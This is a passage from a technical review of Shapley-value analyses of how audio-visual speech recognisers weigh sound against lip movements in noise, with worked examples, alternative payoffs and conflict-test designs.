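Llama-AVSR's audio share falls by only 3 points between clean speech and 0 dB, then by 16 points between 0 and -10 dB. Recognition from sound alone also gets much worse between 0 and -10 dB. Kim and colleagues measured audio-only WERs for Llama-AVSR on LRS2 of 15% at 0 dB, 41% at -5 dB and 86% at -10 dB, although they used a mixture of noises and a version of the model trained on different data.

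The size of the drop is hard to compare across recognisers because they were not all tested with the same babble. Following the original papers, Cappellazzo and colleagues used babble from MUSAN for Whisper-Flamingo and AV-HuBERT, and from NOISEX for the other four. The two recognisers tested with MUSAN babble also had the largest drops on LRS3. *M2S-AVSR* (2026) warns that error rates in noise may not be strictly comparable when researchers generate babble differently, and the same applies to Shapley shares.

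### The type of noise

Music, environmental sounds and speech from MUSAN moved the shares towards video less than babble did. They also caused fewer recognition errors. At -10 dB, the recognisers' WERs were 2.6–7.8% in music and environmental sounds, compared with 26.3–40.9% in babble.

A good recogniser should behave this way. Decibels measure the power of the noise, not how much of the speech it hides. With music at -10 dB, the WER was below 8%, far better than any of these recognisers can achieve from lip movements alone, so much of the speech must still have been usable. There was therefore less reason to switch to the video.

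Cappellazzo and colleagues conclude that SNR is the dominant factor in the balance between sound and video, and that noise type causes only minor variations. But SNR may matter mainly because it roughly indicates how intelligible the speech is. Comparing Shapley shares across noise types at the same audio-only WER, rather than the same SNR, would test this.

### Does the architecture explain the differences?

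Cappellazzo and colleagues suggest, based on the LRS2 results, that the patterns are intrinsic to each model's architecture rather than specific to a dataset. Auto-AVSR fits this well, since its audio share stays flat across noise levels and is nearly the same on LRS2 and LRS3. Whisper-Flamingo doesn't fit, because its audio share at -10 dB is 40% on LRS3 but 88% on LRS2. That difference is larger than the change noise produced in any of the six recognisers.

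They attribute Whisper-Flamingo's high LRS2 share to the smaller LRS2 training set and to its video encoder, which its developers fine-tuned on LRS3 but not on LRS2. This explanation is plausible, but Llama-AVSR and Omni-AVSR also use AV-HuBERT to encode the video, and their LRS2 shares are not unusually high. Perhaps Whisper-Flamingo is more sensitive to the training data because the gates on its video layers start closed, and training determines how far they open. Comparing the learned gate values in the two versions would be a simple way to check this.

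The explanation for Omni-AVSR has a similar problem. On LRS3, it has a higher audio share than the other two recognisers built on language models. Cappellazzo and colleagues think this is because training on audio-only, video-only and audio-visual recognition reinforces a bias towards audio. On LRS2, however, its audio share is 3 to 6 points below Llama-AVSR's at every noise level. Their introduction also credits lip-reading training with helping Omni-AVSR and AV-HuBERT get useful information from the video. The same kind of training may have both effects, but we can't tell from these two recognisers because Omni-AVSR was also trained to work with several levels of token compression. Separating the effects would require training one design with and without the audio-only and video-only tasks.

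At -10 dB, Llama-SMoP has the lowest audio share of these three, 39%. In severe noise it is further from an even split than Llama-AVSR, although Cappellazzo and colleagues had expected it to be more balanced because its sound and video pass through the same experts.

### Auto-AVSR's flat share

Cappellazzo and colleagues attribute Auto-AVSR's constant 57% to the small network that combines its two streams. They argue that this network applies the same learned weights regardless of sound quality, whereas AV-HuBERT's attention can adjust to it.

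They describe the two designs inconsistently. When describing the models and discussing the results, they say Auto-AVSR has the small network, but in the passage on masking they say AV-HuBERT has it and Auto-AVSR has a transformer. The original model papers support the first version, and Jain and Harte also describe AV-HuBERT as using a shared transformer. The swap looks like a writing mistake and doesn't undermine the explanation.

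A more serious problem is that the audio share can change even when the weights are fixed. A transformer's learned weights are also fixed after training. Attention makes it easier to favour one stream depending on the content, but a two-layer network with a nonlinear step between the layers can also do this to some extent. Auto-AVSR's audio encoder can also produce weaker or less distinctive features when the sound is poor, which would lower the audio share even if the network after it were linear.

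The share could also stay near 50% at every noise level because the unfamiliar zeros used for masking disrupt Auto-AVSR's small network more than the loss of speech information does. Masking with average features instead would help distinguish this effect from a real failure to adapt.

Video helps Auto-AVSR more in noise. It barely changes the model's WER on clean LRS3, but in pink noise, errors rose sharply when Lin and Harte hid the lips for part of each word. A constant Shapley share therefore doesn't show that video is equally useful in clean and noisy audio.

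### Changes during a transcript

The balance between sound and video can also change as the decoder generates the transcript. Cappellazzo and colleagues examined this in the 20 longest LRS3 clips. In clean speech, Whisper-Flamingo's audio share rose from 65% to 71%, and Omni-AVSR's from 63% to 72%. At -10 dB, both shares dipped around the middle and then rose substantially towards the end. AV-HuBERT's audio share varied by less than 3 percentage points in either condition.

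They suggest that in noise the words already written help the decoder interpret the sound. If the transcript so far is "she put the", for example, a faint vowel and a final /t/ may be enough to make "bat" likely. This doesn't explain why the share also rises in clean speech, where the sound is easy to interpret. AV-HuBERT's decoder also has the previous words, but its share hardly changes. Cappellazzo and colleagues attribute this to the model's pre-training on both streams.

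AV-HuBERT's decoder may have learned less about language. Whisper and Llama were trained on far more text or speech than the 433 hours used to fine-tune AV-HuBERT, so they may use context better. Starting the same recording at different points could test the context explanation, since a given word would come early in one transcript and late in another.

Noise weakened the link between when a sound or lip movement occurred and which tokens it affected, but did not remove it. In AV-HuBERT at -10 dB, early sounds still mainly affected early tokens and late sounds affected late ones, but a score for how strongly the effects follow this pattern fell from 2.90 in clean speech to 1.70. Cappellazzo and colleagues found similar patterns for the video and in the other recognisers.

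### Clip length and transcription errors

Clip length has no consistent effect on the audio share. With or without noise, the share falls as clips get longer in Whisper-Flamingo and rises slightly in Omni-AVSR. In AV-HuBERT, it falls in clean speech but rises slightly in noise.

Cappellazzo and colleagues propose that longer clips give Whisper-Flamingo's decoder more visual context, and that in Omni-AVSR more audio tokens can reinforce one another. But longer clips also give Whisper-Flamingo more sound and Omni-AVSR more video tokens, so the same reasoning could also explain the opposite results. Clips of different lengths also differ in speaker and content, and longer ones may get fewer sampled orders per feature. A fairer test would cut the same clips to several lengths and use the same number of orders for each.

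The audio share varied much less with how well the recogniser performed than with noise. When clips were grouped by word error rate (WER), Whisper-Flamingo's average audio share was between 38% and 45% in every group at -10 dB, and between 67% and 70% at 2.5 dB. For Omni-AVSR, the ranges were 45–46% at -10 dB and about 60–65% at 2.5 dB. The differences between groups showed no consistent direction.

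Cappellazzo and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models don't adjust their balance to the difficulty of the input. But a high WER can have different causes. A loud background voice should shift the balance towards video, while a speaker facing away from the camera should shift it towards sound. If a group contains both kinds of clip, the shifts can cancel out. Grouping clips by audio-only WER and then by lip-reading WER would separate them.

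The result does show that a clip's audio share is a poor predictor of how accurate its transcript is, at least for these two recognisers at a fixed noise level.

### How low should the audio share be at -10 dB?

Cappellazzo and colleagues write on their project page that at -10 dB "substantially stronger visual dominance would be expected". They don't give an expected share or derive one. At this level the noise has ten times the power of the speech, but the results with music show that plenty of the speech can still be recognisable.

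Even sound that is almost useless by itself can deserve a large share. Suppose the speaker says "bat" and the lips narrow the word down to "pat", "bat" or "mat". A faint trace of the voice may be enough to choose between them, although it would not identify the word without the lips. The log-probabilities of "bat" might be:

| Streams present | Log-probability |
|---|---|
| Neither | -6 |
| Noisy audio | -5 |
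| Video | -4 |
| Both | -1 |

Audio adds 1 when it comes first and 3 when it comes after video, so its Shapley value is the average, 2. Video's Shapley value is 3, so audio's share is 40%. This is about what Cappellazzo and colleagues found at -10 dB, and this recogniser has no bias that needs correcting.

If noisy sound generally helped this much, a recogniser using both sound and video would make far fewer errors than one that only reads lips. We can check this with results for Llama-AVSR on LRS3. Kim and colleagues tested the model in a mixture of noise, speech and music, and Jain and Harte report a WER of 26.2% for its separately trained lip-reading version.

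| SNR | Audio only (%) | Both streams (%) | Benefit over lip reading alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 6.6 | 3.7 | 22.5 |
| -5 dB | 25.8 | 9.5 | 16.7 |
| -10 dB | 75.7 | 23.6 | 2.6 |
| -15 dB | 103.8 | 37.2 | -11.0 |

At -5 dB the sound is still very valuable. At -10 dB it adds little to what a dedicated lip reader achieves, and at -15 dB that lip reader's transcript is more accurate than the recogniser's. These results give some support to the expectation of stronger reliance on video, although the deficit at -15 dB may partly arise because the audio-visual version never learned to read lips as well as the dedicated one. The babble results in *Dr. SHAP-AV* also support this expectation, since WERs of 26.3–40.9% at -10 dB are no better than good lip reading on LRS3.

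Using WER as the payoff gives a rough Shapley share for comparison. If the WER is 100% with neither stream, sound at -10 dB lowers it by 24.3 points when added first and by 2.6 points when added after video, an average of about 13.5. Video lowers it by an average of about 63 points. Audio's share of the improvement is therefore 18%, less than half of the 38–46% that Cappellazzo and colleagues report.

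The 18% and the published shares measure different things, so the difference between them is not the size of the bias. The 18% measures improvement in accuracy and combines two versions of one recogniser in a different kind of noise. The published shares split log-probabilities between sound and lip movements, and they count harmful effects as well as helpful ones. Limited sampling may also push them towards 50%.

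A better reference point would be the same recogniser's audio share when the audio contains babble but none of the target speech. If that share were 35%, most of a 40% share at -10 dB would have to come from something other than the speech, such as the effect of replacing noisy features with zeros. If it were only 5%, the recogniser would probably be responding to speech that is still audible at -10 dB.

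### Is attention to blame?

Cappellazzo and colleagues suspect that the audio share remains high because the decoder's attention stays heavily on the audio whatever its quality, but they don't report attention measurements. Kim and colleagues, who used attention to control how their recognisers decode, state that the total attention to audio varies drastically with the SNR. That makes it unlikely that attention is unaffected by sound quality, though it could still change too little.

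Auto-AVSR is also hard to fit into this explanation. It has the highest audio share of the six at -10 dB on LRS3, but its decoder receives only combined vectors, so it has no separate audio to attend to.

Kim and colleagues tried to correct over-reliance on audio without retraining. Their method, contrastive decoding, moves each prediction away from what the same recogniser would predict from sound alone:

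adjusted score = (1 + λ) × log p(token | both streams) − λ × log p(token | audio only)

With λ at zero, nothing changes. A larger λ favours tokens that become more likely when the recogniser has the video. If Llama-AVSR relies too heavily on audio in noise, a larger correction should work best there, and the results fit this. Of the fixed values tested, 0.1 gave the lowest WER in clean speech and at 0 and -5 dB, while 0.4 was best at -10 and -15 dB. At -10 dB it lowered the WER from 23.6% to 20.3%.

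The smallest correction also lowered the WER in clean speech, from 0.95% to 0.81%. This is about the same relative improvement as at -10 dB, although the audio in clean speech is hardly misleading. The audio-only prediction also depends on the words decoded so far, so subtracting it may correct mistakes caused by language context. Subtracting a prediction made without audio or video would show how much of the improvement comes from context.

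Kim and colleagues' final method adjusts λ for each token, based on the attention to audio and how much the two predictions disagree. It had a WER of 21.7% at -10 dB and kept nearly all of the improvement on clean speech. They cite earlier work, not the Shapley results, for the idea that recognisers rely too much on audio.

### What later work does about noisy audio

The Shapley scores seem to have had little influence on other methods so far. *VIB-AVSR* (Arora, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites *Dr. SHAP-AV* only in a list of recognisers built on language models, even though all three *Dr. SHAP-AV* authors also worked on it. *VIB-AVSR* adds layers to Llama-AVSR that compress the audio information inside the language model, aiming to discard noise while keeping what helps predict the transcript. The video tokens bypass these layers.

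In babble noise on LRS2, this lowered the average WER over -10, -5 and -2 dB from 26.8% to 24.6%. Arora and colleagues report no Shapley shares for the two versions. Comparing them would be informative, because the better recogniser could have a lower audio share if it ignores more of the noise, or a higher one if it extracts more speech from the same sound.

Other researchers build the shift towards video into the system. In *VSRo-200* (2026), a study of Romanian speech, the fusion rule gives the audio less weight when the audio prediction is uncertain. Uncertainty is measured by entropy, which is high when many tokens have similar probabilities. This follows Cappellazzo and colleagues' recommendation to add explicit mechanisms for weighting the streams. The rule doesn't help when the audio prediction is confident but wrong, which can happen when a background voice is clearer than the speaker's.

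Cheng and colleagues object that reducing the weight of noisy audio throws away useful information. Their DoubleHelix system estimates how damaged the audio is and uses the video to repair the audio features, changing them little when the damage is small. A low audio share would be the wrong target for this design because the repaired audio features also contain information from the lips.

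## Influence on the output compared with help towards correct words

An audio share measures how much of the influence on a recogniser's output comes from the audio, whether or not the output is correct. Cappellazzo and colleagues divide the log-probability of the emitted token between the audio and video streams. A stream that raises this log-probability helps the recogniser if the token matches the reference, but contributes to an error if it doesn't.

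The distinction hardly matters in clean speech, because the leading recognisers get about 99 words in 100 right on LRS3. But the claim of a persistent audio bias rests on results in babble at -10 dB, where the recognisers in *Dr. SHAP-AV* had WERs of 26–41%. A good part of the influence that the calculation divided between sound and lip movements was therefore influence on wrong words.

### "Nine" and "mine"

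Suppose a speaker says "nine" in a noisy room and the recogniser writes "mine". The two words sound similar, but the lips close for /m/ and not for /n/, so the video favours the right word. The probabilities in this invented case are:

| Streams present | "mine" (emitted) | "nine" (reference) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Audio | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Video | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.3 |

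The Shapley values for "mine" are

audio = [ln(0.8 / 0.1) + ln(0.6 / 0.05)] / 2 = (2.08 + 2.48) / 2 = 2.28

video = [ln(0.05 / 0.1) + ln(0.6 / 0.8)] / 2 = (−0.69 − 0.29) / 2 = −0.49

and for "nine" they are

audio = [ln(0.1 / 0.1) + ln(0.3 / 0.6)] / 2 = (0 − 0.69) / 2 = −0.35

video = [ln(0.6 / 0.1) + ln(0.3 / 0.1)] / 2 = (1.79 + 1.10) / 2 = 1.45

With absolute values, the audio share is 82% for "mine", the word the recogniser wrote, and 19% for "nine", the word the speaker said. Both figures are right. The sound was mainly responsible for "mine" and made "nine" less likely. Without the sound, the recogniser would have written "nine".

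Switching to the reference token is not enough to make the share a measure of help, because the audio share for "nine" would still be 19% if audio had helped and video had hurt.

Because Shapley values are linear, subtracting the values for "mine" from those for "nine" gives the values for the difference between the two log-probabilities. These are -2.63 for audio and 1.94 for video, which sum to -0.69, so the sound pushed the output towards the wrong word, "mine", more strongly than the lip movements pushed it towards "nine". These differences are more useful for explaining a single substitution than either word's values alone.

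### What a performance-agnostic score is good for

Explaining why the recogniser wrote "mine" requires the values for "mine". An error count would not show that the video lowered the probability of "mine" from 0.8 to 0.6.

A score based on emitted tokens also needs no correct transcript, so a company could calculate it for recordings of its customers' meetings that nobody has transcribed by hand. Mistakes in the reference transcript can't distort the score either, which matters for machine-made references such as those of MV2LRS3, the matched test set of Lin and colleagues.

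Scores of influence on the output still work when the WER is close to zero and video has almost no errors left to correct, which is the other usual argument for them. They have this advantage because they use probabilities instead of word errors, so the log-probability of the reference token has it too.

### Influence that does not help

On MV2LRS3, Whisper-Flamingo makes more errors with video than without it. The video therefore influences the output but on balance makes it worse, so a high video share on these clips would be a warning sign.

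The harm may be greatest when the speaker is turned away from the camera. Lin and colleagues grouped the clips by head angle. With both streams, Whisper-Flamingo's WER was 16.8% for angles up to 30 degrees and 20.4% for angles between 60 and 90 degrees. Its audio-only WER on the whole set was 16.6%. Audio-only results for each group would show whether the side-view clips are also harder to hear.

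Llama-AVSR's WER barely changed with the angle, from 14.2% to 14.1%. Lin and colleagues suggest that its language model makes up for the poor view. A simpler explanation is that the poor view did little harm, because Llama-AVSR's audio-only version does better on this test set than the audio-visual one.

*Dr. SHAP-AV* also found similar audio shares for clips with high and low WERs at the same noise level, so influence and accuracy seem to be only loosely related. Cappellazzo and colleagues recommend weighting the streams by input quality, which assumes a benefit, but an audio share of 40% at -10 dB does not show whether the sound mostly helped or mostly hurt.

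### Payoffs that use the correct transcript

To measure help, a researcher can keep Shapley's rule and change the payoff, which is also called the value function. The obvious replacement is the log-probability of the reference token:

fₜ(C) = log p(rₜ | features in C, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

Here r₁ to rₜ are the tokens of the correct transcript. The calculation takes no longer than the one for emitted tokens, because this transcript is fixed too.

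The difficulty is the text that comes before each token. Suppose the speaker says "she put the bat on the shelf" and the recogniser writes "she put the mat on shelf". There are two simple choices of context, and each has a drawback:

- With the recogniser's own text as context, the words stop lining up. The seventh reference word is "shelf", so the calculation would ask how likely "shelf" is after "she put the mat on shelf". The answer is close to zero whatever the sound and lips contain.
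- With the correct text as context, the words line up, but the recogniser gets corrections that it would not have in real use. It scores "on" after "bat", although it had actually written "mat". Any later error that followed from the first one disappears from the analysis.

Aligning the two transcripts first, as the WER calculation does, helps with substitutions. But a deleted word has no emitted token, and an inserted word has no reference token. The two transcripts may also divide into tokens differently, for instance if "nine" is one token and the wrong word is two.

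Comparing the words only at the first error in each transcript avoids most of these problems. The two texts are identical up to that point, and the decoder outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so one run gives the values for both "bat" and "mat". This comparison would take almost no extra computation, but it would leave out later errors, which may be of a different kind.

Log-probability also doesn't measure the number of correct words. Raising the probability of the right token from one in a million to one in a thousand adds 6.9 to the payoff but almost certainly leaves the transcript unchanged. Raising it from 10% to 90% adds only 2.2 but probably corrects the word.

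Negative WER measures correct words directly, but it is slower to compute because the recogniser has to generate a new transcript, token by token, for each combination of features tested. This takes only four transcripts per clip when the players are the two whole streams, but could take thousands when they are a hundred or more features.

The researcher would also learn very little from most of those transcripts. In an eight-word clip, one error adds 12.5 points to the WER, and restoring a single 40-millisecond feature usually changes no words. WER therefore works better for whole streams than for individual features.

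A WER payoff also depends on what the recogniser outputs when it has neither stream. If it outputs nothing, its WER is 100%. If it outputs ten words for an eight-word clip, its WER can reach 125%, and each stream gets another 12.5 points of credit for preventing those errors. This moves the streams' shares closer together even though the recogniser handles real input in the same way.

Accuracy is simpler still, with a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It suits tasks with a single answer. In speech recognition, it makes more sense for single words than for sentences, because one wrong word would make the whole sentence count as wrong.

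The "nine" example gives these results:

| Payoff | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of "mine" (emitted) | 2.28 | -0.49 |
| Log-probability of "nine" (reference) | -0.35 | 1.45 |
| Reference minus emitted | -2.63 | 1.94 |
| Accuracy | -0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row assumes that the recogniser also gets the word wrong with neither stream, so it is right only when given video alone. Video therefore adds 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes after audio. The audio and video values sum to zero, so neither can be given as a percentage of their total.

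### Averaging over a test set

A value for one word says little about a recogniser in general. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, proposed a method for whole datasets called SAGE (Shapley additive global importance). Its payoff is the reduction in average loss, a number that is large when the model's prediction is far from the truth:

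v(S) = average loss without any inputs − average loss with the inputs in S

If the loss is the negative log-probability of the correct answer, SAGE's payoff amounts to the reference-token payoff averaged over the dataset. Covert and colleagues showed that SAGE values equal the average of the Shapley values for each example's loss. A researcher who has signed reference-token values for every clip can therefore average them to get the SAGE values. The "nine" clip would contribute -0.35 to the average for audio and 1.45 to the one for video, so clips where a stream does harm lower that stream's average.

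With this loss and a perfect model, the payoff equals the mutual information between the inputs and the answer, which is how much the inputs reduce uncertainty about what the speaker said. No stream can have a negative value in this case, because an ideal recogniser would ignore useless video. If a real recogniser has a negative average for a stream, either it uses that stream badly or the method of removing streams has disturbed the recogniser.

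That result holds for the exact definition of SAGE, which averages the model's predictions over all plausible values of the missing inputs. SAGE can therefore credit inputs that the model never uses. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) counts this as a failure because Covert and colleagues wanted to measure how much predictive power each input gives the model. In practice, their algorithm draws the missing inputs at random from other examples, ignoring the inputs that are present. They say that the resulting values depend more on how the model works and less on the information in the inputs.

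*Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* trains a separate model for each combination of streams, so no model has to run with an input missing. For speech, this would mean one recogniser for sound, one for lip movements and one for both, plus a baseline without either. The resulting values measure how much each stream would help someone designing a recogniser, not how one particular recogniser uses it. The method can also use earlier examples with known answers to predict a range for a stream's value on a new example whose answer is unknown. Its tests covered artificial data, handwritten digits and Alzheimer's disease, but not speech.

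A good average value is still not enough to decide whether to keep a stream. If sound and lip movements carry the same information, each gets half the credit, even though removing either one would not make recognition worse. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen showing that Shapley's axioms do not guarantee a good choice of inputs. Someone deciding whether to buy cameras should compare the error rates with and without them.

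### Giving credit for correct answers

Wei, Feng and colleagues, in *Enhancing Multimodal Cooperation via Sample-level Modality Valuation*, calculate a truth-based value for each stream in each example. They use it to find examples in which one stream contributes too little, and then train the model more on that stream. A stream's contribution can vary between examples because, for instance, a motorcycle is hard to see in one video while its wheel is clearly visible in another.

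The payoff is the number of streams the model is given if it answers correctly, and zero otherwise. If the model is right with sound alone, with video alone and with both, each stream gets a value of 1. A value below 1 marks a stream as contributing too little.

This payoff gives a stream credit just for being present. Suppose a model ignores the video and is right whenever it has the sound. The payoff is 1 with sound, 0 with video and 2 with both, so video gets (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, although it never changes an answer. With ordinary accuracy, video would get zero. The resulting score therefore doesn't measure how much a stream helps, but the payoff may still be good enough for choosing training examples, since 0.5 is below the threshold.

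Wei and colleagues also assume in their theoretical analysis that adding a stream never lowers the payoff, because extra streams have usually helped in practice. The "nine" example breaks this assumption, since adding the sound to the video turns a right answer into a wrong one. Three of the five recognisers on MV2LRS3 also did worse with video than without it. Wei and colleagues' experiments were on classification, where a model chooses one label for a clip.

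### Negative values in OMD-Bench

Al Nazi, Dipta and Parvez (2026) used accuracy as the payoff for ten models that take video, sound and text. In their *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, or OMD-Bench, all three streams start out representing the same thing, such as a dog barking. The models answer a multiple-choice question about it, with one option for declining to answer. The researchers replaced one, two or all three streams with material about something else, and counted a stream as present if they had not replaced it.

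People could recognise the subject about equally well from each stream, in 93–95% of cases. But the Shapley value of sound was negative in seven of the ten models, and Al Nazi and colleagues left out the percentage shares for those seven. Gemini 2.0 shows why. Its accuracy on the version of the test with AI-generated video and sound was:

| Streams left unchanged | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 81.8 |
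| Audio | 10.2 |
| Video | 65.5 |
| Text | 80.0 |
| Audio and video | 62.0 |
| Audio and text | 82.4 |
| Video and text | 90.2 |
| All three | 89.8 |

The Shapley values are about -24 points for audio, 7 for video and 25 for text. They add up to 8, the difference between 89.8 and 81.8. As percentages of that total, the values would be -302% for audio, 92% for video and 310% for text. With absolute values, the shares would be 43% for audio and 44% for text, as if the model benefited about equally from both.

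Al Nazi and colleagues conclude that sound is "actively detrimental" in most of the models. The accuracy figures don't support this very well, because the right answer changes between the rows of the table. It is nearly always to decline when all three streams have been replaced, and nearly always to give the fact about the original subject when any stream is unchanged. Gemini 2.0 scores 81.8% when all three are replaced, mostly by declining to answer. When only the sound is unchanged, it has to give the fact, and it does so 10.2% of the time.

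That one comparison, a drop of 71.6 points with a weight of one third, accounts for nearly all of audio's -24. If the fact had also been the right answer in the first row, Gemini 2.0 could have scored at most about 19%, because it declined in 81% of cases. Audio's value would then be between -3 and +3 points. That range fits the rest of the table better, since replacing the sound but not the video or text changes the accuracy by only 0.4 points.

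The same feature of the payoff inflates the values of models that rarely decline. VideoLLaMA2 scored only 16.1% with everything replaced, and its audio value is +14 points. About 12 of those points come from the gap between that score and its 51.4% with only the sound unchanged. A version of VideoLLaMA2 that declined more often in hopeless cases would have a lower audio value, even if it used sound in the same way.

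A payoff based on correct answers therefore needs the same definition of "correct" for every combination of streams. Speech recognition meets this condition more easily, because the reference transcript stays the same however little input the recogniser receives.

### Auto-AVSR under several measures

Auto-AVSR is a good test of whether influence and help agree, because researchers have measured both for it. The studies all describe a version trained on 3,448 hours, but they may not have used identical weights. Lin and Harte list LRS2 among its training data, but Lin and colleagues do not, and Cappellazzo and colleagues may have used a separate version for their LRS2 results. All the audio-only figures come from a separately trained model.

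*Multilingual Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with Hybrid CTC/RNN-T Fast Conformer* (2024) lists Auto-AVSR's error rates in noise with both streams beside those from sound alone. Together with the earlier results, they give this picture:

| Measure | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Audio share | LRS3, babble, from clean to -10 dB | about 57% throughout |
| WER without and with video | LRS3, clean | 1.0% and 0.9% |
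| WER without and with video | LRS3, babble at -7.5 dB | 8.3% and 5.6% |
| WER without and with video | LRS3, white noise at -7.5 dB | 88.9% and 24.2% |
| WER without and with video | MV2LRS3, no added noise | 16.4% and 14.0% |
| Effective SNR gain | pink noise, 0 dB reference | 3.7 dB on LRS2, 2.5 dB on LRS3 |
| WER with lips visible and partly hidden | LRS2, pink noise at 0 dB | 3.5% and 5.9–6.1% |

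The benefit of video ranges from 0.1 points in clean speech to 65 points in white noise, even though the audio share stays constant. The modest gain in decibels is consistent with this, because good recognition from sound alone keeps that gain low.

The constant share may still be reasonable in babble. We can calculate the audio share from the separately trained models, using WER as the payoff and assuming that the recogniser outputs nothing when it has neither stream. The lip-reading model has a WER of 19.1%.

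| Condition on LRS3 | Audio's value (points) | Video's value (points) | Audio's share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 58.6 | 40.5 | 59 |
| Babble, -7.5 dB | 52.6 | 41.8 | 56 |
| White noise, -7.5 dB | 3.0 | 72.8 | 4 |

In babble, audio's share of the benefit hardly falls either. Auto-AVSR learned to handle this babble in training and still gets about 92% of the words right from sound alone at -7.5 dB, so it would gain little by relying more on the video. The shares are close to the published 57% partly by chance, since the two calculations use different payoffs and remove a stream in different ways. Still, the results weaken the argument that a flat share in babble shows a failure to adapt, at least down to -7.5 dB.

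White noise would be a much better test, but Cappellazzo and colleagues did not calculate Auto-AVSR's audio share in it. In white noise, adding the sound first raises accuracy by 11 points, but adding it after the video lowers accuracy by 5 points, because the audio-visual model's WER of 24.2% is worse than the lip-reading model's 19.1%. Either the sound causes Auto-AVSR to make errors, or the audio-visual model reads lips less accurately than the dedicated model. If the audio share stayed near 57%, the recogniser would be giving a great deal of weight to sound that contributes almost nothing to correct words. If the share fell sharply, it would be hard to maintain that Auto-AVSR combines its streams with fixed weights regardless of sound quality.

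## Checking reliance with conflicting inputs and blocked pathways

Making sound and lip movements disagree tests more directly which of them determines the output. In a conflict test, the recogniser gets the sound of one sentence and the lip movements of another, and the experimenter counts how many words from each appear in the transcript. Both streams are still real speech, although the combination is unusual. Another approach leaves the inputs unchanged and blocks the path inside the model from one stream to the output.

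### How to run a conflict test

1. Transcribe each clip with its own sound and video.
2. Keep the sound, but repeat the first image of the mouth for the whole clip.
3. Keep the sound, but use video of the same speaker saying other words for the same length of time. The two sentences should have no content words in common.
4. Use the same noise and decoder settings in all three runs.
5. Compare each transcript with both sentences, and count the words that match only the sound, only the lips, or neither.

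Words like "the" will match by chance, so the experimenter should also count matches with a third, unrelated sentence. The reference is always the words in the sound. This avoids the distortion in the OMD-Bench values, which arose because the right answer changed.

Freezing the mouth removes information, while showing the wrong lips also adds misleading information. Suppose a recogniser has a WER of 6% with the matching video, 9% with a frozen mouth and 17% with the wrong lips. The matching video then lowers WER by 3 points compared with the frozen mouth, and the wrong lips raise it by 8. A test with only the wrong lips would show an effect of 11 points, nearly four times the benefit of the video. The frozen mouth alone gives a measure of that benefit, but doesn't show how easily mismatched video causes errors.

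A frozen mouth suggests that the speaker is silent, so it isn't completely neutral. If the lips are closed in the first image, they also fit the /b/ of "bat" in every frame. LRS3 has hardly any mismatched clips, so training on it gives a recogniser almost no examples of either replacement. Some of the loss with a frozen mouth may therefore come from conflict or unfamiliarity.

### Frozen and wrong lips in a speech restorer

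*Read My Lips* (Razlighi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) used both replacements on a system that repairs damaged recordings. A lip-reading component produces candidate transcripts, a language model can correct them from context, and a generator produces new speech from the text, the video and the damaged sound. Whisper has to transcribe this speech before WER can be calculated, so a higher WER can result from unclear speech even when the system chose the right words.

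The researchers changed only the video that the generator received. The wrong lips came from another part of the same source video, without any of the target content words. The generator still had the transcript that the lip reader had produced from the right lips. The following WERs are for 914 samples in which babble covered either four words or the whole 4.8-second clip:

| Babble | Right lips (%) | Frozen mouth (%) | Wrong lips (%) |
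|---|---|---|---|
| -10 dB, four words | 18.9 | 23.6 | 29.1 |
| -10 dB, whole clip | 47.1 | 71.4 | 102.4 |
| -20 dB, four words | 25.4 | 35.0 | 38.9 |
| -20 dB, whole clip | 70.4 | 115.4 | 115.7 |

With babble at -10 dB throughout the clip, removing the correct lip movements worsens the score by 24 points, and adding mismatched ones worsens it by another 31. At -20 dB, mismatched lip movements seem to do no extra harm, probably because the output with a frozen mouth is already useless. This is the reverse of the floor effect in clean speech. Random variation can't explain the losses, since generating the speech twice from the same input changed the average scores by at most 0.1 points.

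The results look different when the damage is a silent gap of one to ten words. With the right lips, the generator filled 38.8% of 1,877 gaps exactly. This fell to 36.6% with a frozen mouth and 32.5% with the wrong lips, so about two thirds of the total drop came from misleading lips.

These figures understate how much the whole system depends on the video, because the lip reader's transcript still came from the correct video. When the lip reader also received the wrong video, the average loss in severe noise grew from 31.6 to 40.9 points. The figures also don't show where the wrong words in the output came from. A full conflict test would count how many of those words matched what was said in the wrong video.

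### A second voice as a natural conflict

Conflicts also occur in ordinary recordings, when someone off camera talks over the person on screen. The sound then contains two sentences, and the lips match only one of them. Razlighi and colleagues added a second speaker with about three times the power of the first and tested three recognisers:

| Recogniser | WER from lips alone (%) | WER from lips and sound (%) |
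|---|---|---|
| Auto-AVSR | 49.4 | 93.6 |
| USR 2.0 | 47.4 | 104.3 |
| Llama-AVSR | 58.8 | 90.4 |

Adding the sound roughly doubles the errors for two of the recognisers and raises them by half for the third. Whisper, which uses only the sound, has a WER of 104.8%. The audio-visual recognisers probably transcribed much of the louder speaker's sentence, although a jumble of both speakers' sentences could produce the same WER.

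The recordings contained enough information for a lower error rate. VisualVoice, a system that uses the speaker's face to separate one voice from another, reduced Whisper's WER to 20.7% on the clips it could process. In this case, the recognisers failed to use the lips to choose the right voice, and a test with babble might not have revealed this.

### The McGurk effect

People who hear /ba/ while watching someone say /ga/ often report /da/, which matches neither the sound nor the lips. McGurk and MacDonald described this illusion in 1976. If a recogniser also produces /da/ from this mismatched pair, but not from the sound or lips alone, its output must depend on both.

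*Artificial Neural Networks Trained on Noisy Speech Exhibit the McGurk Effect* (Grasse and Tata, 2024) uses nine sets of three real words. In one set, the sound is "bat", the lip movements are for "vet", and the expected fusion is "vat". In another, the sound "mail" with lip movements for "deal" should give "nail". There are ten recordings of each combination, five from a man and five from a woman, for a total of 90 conflicting clips.

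They tested AV-HuBERT, the older recogniser Deep AVSR and a small network of their own. For each conflicting clip, they checked whether the network's internal vectors were most similar to those for ordinary recordings of the word in the audio, the word on the lips or the fused word. Because they did not use transcripts, the test shows how the networks represent the clips, not what a decoder would write.

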